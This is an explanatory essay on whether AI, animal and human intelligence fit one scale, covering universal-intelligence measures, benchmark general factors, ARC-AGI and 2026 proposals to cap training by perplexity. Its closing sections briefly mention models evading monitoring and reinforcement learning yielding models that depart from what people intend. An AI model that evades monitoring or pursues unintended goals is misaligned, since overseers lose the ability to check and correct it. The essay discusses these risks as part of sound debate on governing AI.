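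The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop the objection more fully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They argue against the "linear model", which places all intelligent beings at least roughly on one scale. They point out that the model concerns how beings rank, not how fast intelligence grows, but that anyone who draws a curve of exploding intelligence needs it because the vertical axis requires a single scale. Their argument has five steps.

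1. People keep moving the standard of "human-level" intelligence. Chess seemed to be a pinnacle of the human intellect until machines mastered it.
2. The standard is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh one collection of strengths and weaknesses against another.
3. It favours whatever people happen to be good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so it is unclear why people should be the standard.
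4. There may be no single underlying ability that would settle the weights. Seeing objects in a cluttered room, grasping with five fingers and solving word puzzles all take intelligence, but they need not draw on one common capacity.
5. General intelligence is then just the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, and no list or weighting of goals and environments is privileged.

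The first step is the weakest, because a researcher can fix a standard and keep to it. The third matters less if the question is about people, such as which jobs a machine could take over. The fourth depends partly on evidence. People's scores on different tests are correlated, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that a test that measures a broad ability in one species may not measure one in a machine.

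The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that if a system has an intelligence of 3.56 according to some Model X, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. The invented example supports this claim for the mouse and the language model, and the reversals among food-storing birds are a real case. But "always" is too strong. The person came first under both weightings above, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines and driverless cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Reasonable weightings can evidently rank some pairs the same way. How often they do depends on how strongly abilities are correlated, which researchers can measure.

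Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the likely profile of AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They regard this as a blind spot, like a person's susceptibility to optical illusions, not proof that the program lacks intelligence. A brilliant result on one test likewise proves little about a program's other abilities. By this reasoning, LeCun was wrong if he meant that a machine that can't drive must be unintelligent overall, and Wang was wrong if he took one proof as a sign of superhuman ability in general.

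### Savants and specialists

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. Her *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026) contrasts AGI with "savant" systems, which are far above people in some areas and far below them in others. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain her view, "strict AGI" means a machine that behaves just like a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. Chatbots already exceed people in some ways, so developers would have to make them worse at certain things, as well as fix all their weaknesses, to meet this definition. Schneider concludes that strict AGI need not come before superintelligence, and that anyone waiting for a machine that acts like a person may get no warning of superintelligence.

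The same reasoning applies to a machine that acts like a mouse. Developers have no reason to remove a model's ability to write software just to make its abilities match a mouse's.

LeCun also challenges the human standard. In his conversation with Manyika, he says human intelligence is "not general at all", because evolution fitted it to what the species needed to survive. If it were general, he says, a $30 gadget could not beat people at chess. People also used to calculate tables of logarithms for a living, which computers do far better. So the human level is one specialised set of abilities among many, and it is hard to see why machines should pass through it.

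Yet LeCun also told Manyika that machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in all domains. A machine that at least matched people in every domain and beat them in one would rank higher without anyone having to weight the domains. Bostrom defines superintelligence in nearly the same way, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. One can therefore reject the single scale and still expect superintelligence. The objection to a single scale mainly affects the years before then, when machines are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, which is the period the staged-progress claim describes.

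Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this mixed state will probably last, because machines and brains work so differently that people will keep some advantages. This is a reasonable guess about the near future, but a difference in design doesn't guarantee a lasting advantage. Chess programs work very differently from brains, yet even Carlsen has almost no chance against the best of them.

### Averaging over every environment

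The most ambitious defence of a single scale tries to include every possible task and derive the weights from a general principle. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They want a measure that works for people, dogs, flies and chatbots alike. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions, so a mouse pressing a lever for food fits the definition as well as a program does. Their measure is

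Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, described by what it does after any given history of observations, rewards and actions.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward it pays out never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
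- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of their example environments, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so that the rewards can't add up to more than 1. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its V is 0.5. An agent that always guesses two heads has a V of 0.25.

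The factor 2^(−K(μ)) sets each environment's weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter justify this rule by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula gives the same four numbers followed by 58. An agent that favours simple explanations will tend to do well in simple environments, which count more towards its score.

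LeCun cites the "no free lunch" theorems against the idea of general intelligence. If every possible sequence of coin tosses counts equally, any rule for predicting the next toss is right half the time, so no predictor is better than another. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure because it gives environments unequal weights.

The measure gives sensible results for simple agents. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one rather complex environment, and it is useless in nearly all others. A basic program that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

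Legg and Hutter remark, however, that much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. So even if everyone accepted this scale, it wouldn't necessarily rank the mouse, the dog and the person in the order that the staged-progress claim depends on.

### The choice of reference machine

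The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter define K relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer with its own language. Mazes, for example, are simple if that language has a built-in command for drawing them, and so is arithmetic if it has one for multiplication.

A second invented example shows how this can change a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and an arithmetic game. A mouse earns 0.8 in the maze and 0.1 in the game, and a language model earns 0.1 in the maze and 0.8 in the game. The table sets the weight of the more complex environment to 1 to keep the numbers readable.

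| Reference machine | Maze | Arithmetic game | Mouse | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 bits, weight 4 | 12 bits, weight 1 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Second | 15 bits, weight 1 | 12 bits, weight 8 | 1.6 | 6.5 |

The choice of machine has a limited effect. A program that translates one machine's language into the other's has a fixed length, so changing machines can lengthen the description of an environment by at most that many bits. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on the length of its description, so a translator of only 20 bits allows the weight to change by a factor of about a million.

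Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machines are simple, though they had no satisfactory rule for choosing among them.

Hutter later co-wrote *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which proves that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives that behaviour almost the highest possible score. The proof uses an environment that gives an agent no further reward once it departs from the chosen behaviour. The reference machine is chosen so that this environment has an extremely short description and therefore gets most of the weight. Leike and Hutter call the resulting score "entirely subjective".

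A defender of the universal measure can answer that nobody would choose such a machine in good faith. Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural, but report that attempts to define a natural reference machine have failed. Someone therefore still has to judge which weights are reasonable, much as in the four-task example.

The same work also proves that, for any two agents that behave differently, one can construct an environment that rewards the first forever and never rewards the second after their behavior diverges. No agent therefore dominates any other across all computable environments, so comparing profiles alone can't place even a superintelligence above a program that does nothing in the partial order. Dominance becomes useful only after someone limits the comparison to the environments that matter, and people can disagree about which those are, just as they disagree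 about weights.

Another question is why simple environments should count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify this weighting. A real kitchen would take an enormously long program to describe, so it would have almost no weight in the sum, even though it is the kind of place where a mouse's intelligence is useful. Legg and Hutter can reply that an agent that handles simple patterns well will usually handle the simple patterns inside a complicated world. That is plausible for a flexible learner, but much less so for an animal whose skills depend on whiskers and a sense of smell.

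Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no procedure can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating the score by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each and weighting the results. Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test is "not straightforward".

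### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child knows less and makes more mistakes but may learn faster, so the answer depends on whether intelligence means present ability or the capacity to gain new abilities. The AI researcher François Chollet takes the second view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data.

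In outline, each task adds

value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the system's score, which is an average over a chosen set of tasks. "Skill" is how well the system ends up doing. "Difficulty" runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the task requires the system to go beyond what worked in training. "Priors" are the relevant knowledge it started with, and "experience" is the relevant new information it received while learning.

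Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5 and a value of 1. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.4, which is then divided by the sum of each system's priors and experience. If that sum is 0.2 for the first system and 0.8 for the second, the first scores 2 and the second scores 0.5, although they are equally good at the task.

A measure that counts prior knowledge against a learner could change how a language model compares with a mouse. Training on trillions of words may have given the model a great deal of relevant knowledge, but evolution also gave the mouse a great deal of relevant knowledge about finding its way around. Nobody knows how to measure either amount well enough to say whether the model or the mouse would score higher.

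Some researchers object to including efficiency at all. Legg and Hutter imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person, and they say nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. This is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size or computing power, but Chollet divides it by information. Legg and Hutter's own measure also gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from little data, so the two definitions are closer on this point than they seem.

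They differ more over the choice of tasks. Chollet rejects the idea of one absolute scale for all minds. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which is general only within limits, since even the fittest person would not survive long on the surface of Venus. The mind has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

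Chollet asks researchers to choose a range of tasks openly and state how much each one counts. For AI he recommends tasks that matter to people, and he calls a human-centred frame of reference "not only legitimate" but necessary. His definition can therefore produce a single number, but not one that is neutral between species. A mouse would score badly largely because the tasks were chosen for their importance to people.

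Chollet used the definition to design ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising examples. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. This is the problem of weights again, because a test that uses only one kind of puzzle gives every other task a weight of zero.

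### What a rough scale can predict

Chollet wants his definition to be useful and doesn't claim that it is the only true one. This suggests the most practical defence of a single number. A consumer price index also depends on weights that someone chose. Two sensible baskets of goods may give different answers about whether Lyon is more expensive than Turin, but every basket will show a tenfold rise in all prices. In the same way, a rough intelligence scale could be reliable for large differences even if small ones depended on the weights.

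METR's time horizon is a scale of this modest kind. People can use it to estimate which software tasks next year's models will finish without regarding it as a measure of intelligence. Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of AI performance doubling at regular intervals. The time horizon has since provided some, though mainly for software.

An intelligence scale can be trusted to the extent that it predicts something besides the scores used to build it. IQ predicts how well people will do at school. For animals, a comparable outcome to predict is hard to find. Legg and Hutter point out that if success meant having many offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

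A scale that covers both animals and machines is even harder to justify. Suppose a new machine scores 40 on the equal-weight scale, the same as the mouse. The score alone doesn't show whether the machine can find food, write software or do a little of each. Among language models built in similar ways, a higher average on one group of tests may well predict better results on another, and researchers have measured how strongly the scores are correlated. Such a correlation would justify a scale for language models, but placing a mouse on it would require separate evidence.

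### Equal scores and equal profiles

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that someone does find a valid single number, and that AI progresses without jumps. AI starts below the mouse and ends above the person, so at some point it must have the mouse's score. This follows from continuity alone, and to that extent the staged-progress claim is right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it to climbing a mountain. Everyone who reaches the summit must pass the three-quarter mark, but they needn't all take the same path. (They themselves deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.)

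The four-task example shows how different the paths can be. Suppose the language model's scores on the two physical tasks stay at 10 while it improves at the other two. With equal weights, its overall score matches the mouse's when it reaches, for example, 80 on written questions and 60 on software. Its software score is then twice the person's, but it is still nearly helpless at everything the mouse does well. A safety researcher who studied it would therefore learn almost nothing about mice.

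The model would also have trouble reaching "human level" on this measure, because even perfect scores on questions and software would bring its average to only 55, against the person's 60. It could stay below human level for years while doing software work that no person could do. Whether such a system is dangerous depends on its individual scores, but a regulator who waited for the average to reach 60 would not act until the model got better at crossing rooms.

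A machine could also surpass people before reaching mouse level if mouse level means matching a mouse on every task. The person in the example doesn't meet that standard, scoring 50 for finding food against the mouse's 90. A machine that scored 91, 51, 71 and 31 would beat the person at all four tasks without reaching mouse level. This couldn't happen if people did at least as well as mice on every task, because any machine that beat people on every task would then beat mice too.

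Even a valid number would not show how long each stage would last. Kelly quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects each new level of AI to need exponentially more computation and complexity than the last. Since those inputs also grow exponentially, he expects the levels to arrive at a steady pace. That pace might give people time at each animal-level stage, but only if his levels correspond to animals, and nothing in his argument connects them.

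If the average score rises by 20 points a year, it stays within five points of the mouse's for six months. Companies also don't release every intermediate version of a model, so one model might score 35 and its successor 50, with no released model scoring 40. The successor would have scored 40 at some point during its training, perhaps for a few days, when hardly anyone outside the company could have tested it.

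## What test scores show about a common factor in AI ability

Language models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming and general knowledge too. If this always held, one number per model would predict every score, and language models, at least, could be placed on a single scale. To measure how close they come to this, researchers extract a general factor from a table of their scores, as psychologists do with people and mice.

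Here is an invented table of five models and three tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 35 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 40 |

To put the tests on the same scale, we first subtract each test's average (50, 40 and 30) from its scores and divide by a measure of its spread (10, 10 and 5 points). We then find the weighted average of the rescaled scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In this table every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7, so the three weights are equal and the factor score is a plain average.

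| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Programming | Factor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The squares of the 15 adjusted scores add up to 30. Replacing each score with its model's factor score reduces that sum to 24, so the factor accounts for 24/30, or 80%, of the variation. That is about twice the usual share for people's test scores. Models A, B and C have the same factor score, −1, even though A is relatively best at programming, B at mathematics and C at knowledge.

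(This calculation is principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper sets aside the variation peculiar to each test and usually gives a somewhat lower percentage.)

### The factor in real models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, which left 591. The 12 tests covered subjects including common sense, school mathematics, history, law and health. Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.

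The factor also correlated moderately (0.54) with a measure outside the tests, the model's number of parameters. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

The difference from people is partly because models don't get tired, so researchers can give them thousands of questions and measure their scores very precisely. But the six shortest tests still had an average correlation of 0.63. A more serious limitation is that none of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, which any full intelligence test for people includes. Ilić and Gignac therefore called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than general intelligence.

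Other researchers have found much the same with different models and tests. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for a small set of numbers linking a model's compute to its more complex abilities. Three components captured about 97% of the variation in their data, and the first alone nearly 80%. Other studies include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

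| Source | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

An earlier analysis of 29 models, by Burnell and colleagues in 2023, instead found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension accounted for only 33% of the variation that the tests shared, though its correlation with reasoning was 0.51. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which took decades to get right in psychology. With 29 models, chance could also explain the conflict.

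### Why the correlations are so high

A sample of AI models that covers several years will show a strong general factor even if models of the same age differ in many ways, because later models generally do better than early ones across different tests. Krakauer points this out about his own data, which run from 2019 to 2025. Similarly, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged four to fourteen, because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

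Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, slightly below the 0.79 within categories. It also cautions about these correlations that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Age can't fully explain Ilić and Gignac's result, since half of their models had been on the leaderboard for less than five months. But those models had much else in common. Most were small, with a median of about 7 billion parameters, and many were adaptations of the same few originals. Developers also train nearly all language models on overlapping text from the internet and work to improve them on the same well-known tests.

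To reduce the effect of age, Krakauer divided the models into periods and repeated the analysis on four tests. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, when developers improved models mainly by making them bigger. It accounted for 64% among those released after September 2024, when models that reason at length appeared. The fall would make sense if reasoning training helps much more with mathematics than with recalling facts. But the last group has only four models, which can produce at most three components, so the largest must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random.

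Rankings are also noisier than they look. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found substantial measurement noise in the aggregate scores. A general factor can reliably separate a weak model from a strong one but still leave the order of two similar models uncertain.

### A single index of capability

Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so the models of 2020 and 2026 have few informative tests in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by giving models and tests positions on the same scale. Their equation is

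score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. On an invented test with D = 2 and α = 3, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) would score 23% and GPT-5 (2.65) would score 88%. Two models that took different tests can still be compared through other models that took both tests.

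The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They concede that no single number really captures a model's capabilities, but they used one to see how well the simplest approach would work. The equation fits the scores well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation in tests with more than 40 scores. The index also predicts METR's time horizons well, accounting for 85% of the variation in their logarithm, compared with a median of 62% for single tests. The fitted conversion gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 one of about three hours.

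Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. Extending that trend from GPT-5 for 13 months gives a horizon of roughly 27 hours in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon that month was about a working week, so the forecast was somewhat low, but it would still have given a fair idea of what was coming in software.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses different units. It reports that the frontier has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. By this measure, the rate of progress more than doubled, but there was no sudden jump in scores.

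Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than the index predicted on a programming test and worse on one that requires recognising places from images, while Google's models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the pattern left after removing the general factor and names it "Claudiness" after the Claude models. The models do have different strengths, but these differences are small compared with those between any of the models and an animal.

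### Measuring the gaps

The best-known evidence of uneven capability is a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks involved in developing and marketing a new product, consultants who used GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher. In another task, consultants gave business advice based on a spreadsheet and interview notes. About 84% of those without AI got it right, compared with about 65% of those with AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his colleagues called the boundary between tasks where AI helped and tasks where it didn't a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks on either side looked about equally hard.

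GPT-4 is long out of date, and that gap has probably closed, but the difficulty for users remains. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its errors are local and people can't predict where they will occur.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure the whole profile of AI abilities. They defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence and scored each out of 10.

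| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the gap between the best and worst abilities grew from 8 points to 10, and the standard deviation across the ten abilities rose from 2.7 to 3.1. Both models scored zero for storing new information from one session to the next. The total depends on weighting the abilities equally, which is open to dispute. Someone who thinks a mind is severely impaired if it lacks any one of these abilities might multiply the scores instead of adding them, which would give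 both models a total of zero.

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start from the tasks instead of the models. Their method, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales, such as how much attention, reasoning or specialised knowledge it demands, mostly from 0 to 5. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers rated about 16,000 questions and profiled 15 language models. Using the profiles, they predicted with about 88% accuracy whether GPT-4o and a large Llama model would answer unfamiliar questions correctly.

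Rating the demands of each question has an advantage over using a general factor, because those demands stay the same whoever is answering. A general factor depends on which models are in the sample, so adding a hundred new ones can change what it measures. Researchers could in principle rate the demands of a maze or a kitchen in the same way, then compare a model with a mouse on each scale separately. The existing scales are for written questions, however, so researchers would first have to write new ones for touch and movement.

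### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI series of puzzles to find gaps in AI ability. Language models did poorly on the first version for years. GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, but that December an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76%, or 88% with much more compute.

Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version in March 2025, on which o3 scored about 3%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 85%. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored below 1% at launch. Scores on the second version rose so much in less than a year that the third version's launch scores are a poor guide to what models will be able to do by December 2026.

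It is hard to tell from the three versions whether the gaps are shrinking. Developers closed each gap quickly once they had a test for it, and the designers then looked for another. The designers chose puzzles that models failed, so low scores on a new version don't prove that models are as uneven as before. High scores on an old version don't prove that models have become more even, either.

A fixed list of abilities is a fairer test. On Hendrycks's list, seven of the ten scores rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and three did not change, which suggests that many gaps were shrinking, but not all at a similar rate. More recent evidence also suggests uneven progress. Models now do very well on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but METR found in November 2026 that they still did badly on some tasks requiring judgment.

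### What the factor leaves out

Test scores can show a strong general factor even when models have large gaps in ability, because the factor describes how models differ from one another. Tests that all models fail, or all pass, add nothing to it. If every model is equally bad at remembering yesterday's conversation, for example, factor analysis won't reveal that weakness.

The same reasoning applies to other kinds of mind. Suppose a mouse takes the three tests in the invented table and scores zero on each. Its adjusted scores are −5, −4 and −6, so its factor score is −5, far below model A's. A stone would get the same score. The arithmetic is correct, but the score doesn't measure how well a mouse finds food.

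People don't fit on the scale either, even though they can take the tests. In Ho and colleagues' equation, a higher capability, C, can only raise a score. In March 2026, people did far better than the leading models on the ARC-AGI games, so their C would have to be higher than the models'. But the models could already solve some of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, which almost no one can solve, so a typical person's C would also have to be lower than the models', which is impossible.

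For a robot, the answer would depend on how its developers built it. A robot built from a language model might share much of that model's profile of abilities. Its language scores could then help predict how well it follows instructions, but they would be of little use in predicting whether it can hold a wet glass.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used the idea of a single intelligence scale in a proposal for controlling AI. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should track how well their models predict text. He regards most other techniques as ways to use the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

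The measure works as follows. A model reads a text it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p) over all tokens,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. Researchers also call the log-perplexity measured before later training the pretraining loss.

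Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

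Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

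Perplexity has a defect as a measure of how far AI is above people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token and found that they were consistently worse at it than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure AI passed the human level years ago, when it still could not reliably do long multiplication. A company can use perplexity to rank its models, but someone has to decide separately which of them is too far beyond people.

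### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praises Pachocki for publishing the data, and he releases Anthropic's own loss curve. He mainly objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and get rewards for success.

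凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their overall capability scores are 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, whose losses are also roughly equal. The 22-point gap between their scores equals about a year and a half of progress at the ECI's recent rate, if the two scores use similar units.

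OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining performance changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Someone watching only perplexity would have missed nearly all the progress of that period. Pretraining performance has improved a great deal since then, starting with GPT-5.3, so perplexity may have become more useful again. However, Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is partly a measurement artefact.

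Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He used 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download and fitted a line that predicts the ECI from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. If the result carries over to the leading companies, which he thinks is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

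Companies could also evade the cap. Kaplan says that changes in training could worsen a model's measured loss without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

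Even honest companies can't directly compare their perplexity figures. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total −ln(p) of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.77. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this, as long as everyone used the same text.

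Kaplan's last objection is that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worry more about what happens when the limit ends. Companies would have kept finding better algorithms without using them, so a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. A limit meant to make progress gradual could then end in a jump, unless it also restricted research on algorithms.

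Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Overall capability is another single number, so like any other index, it depends on how its components are weighted. The other two are specific abilities that could make a model dangerous, and a developer can set a limit on either without deciding how intelligent the model is overall.
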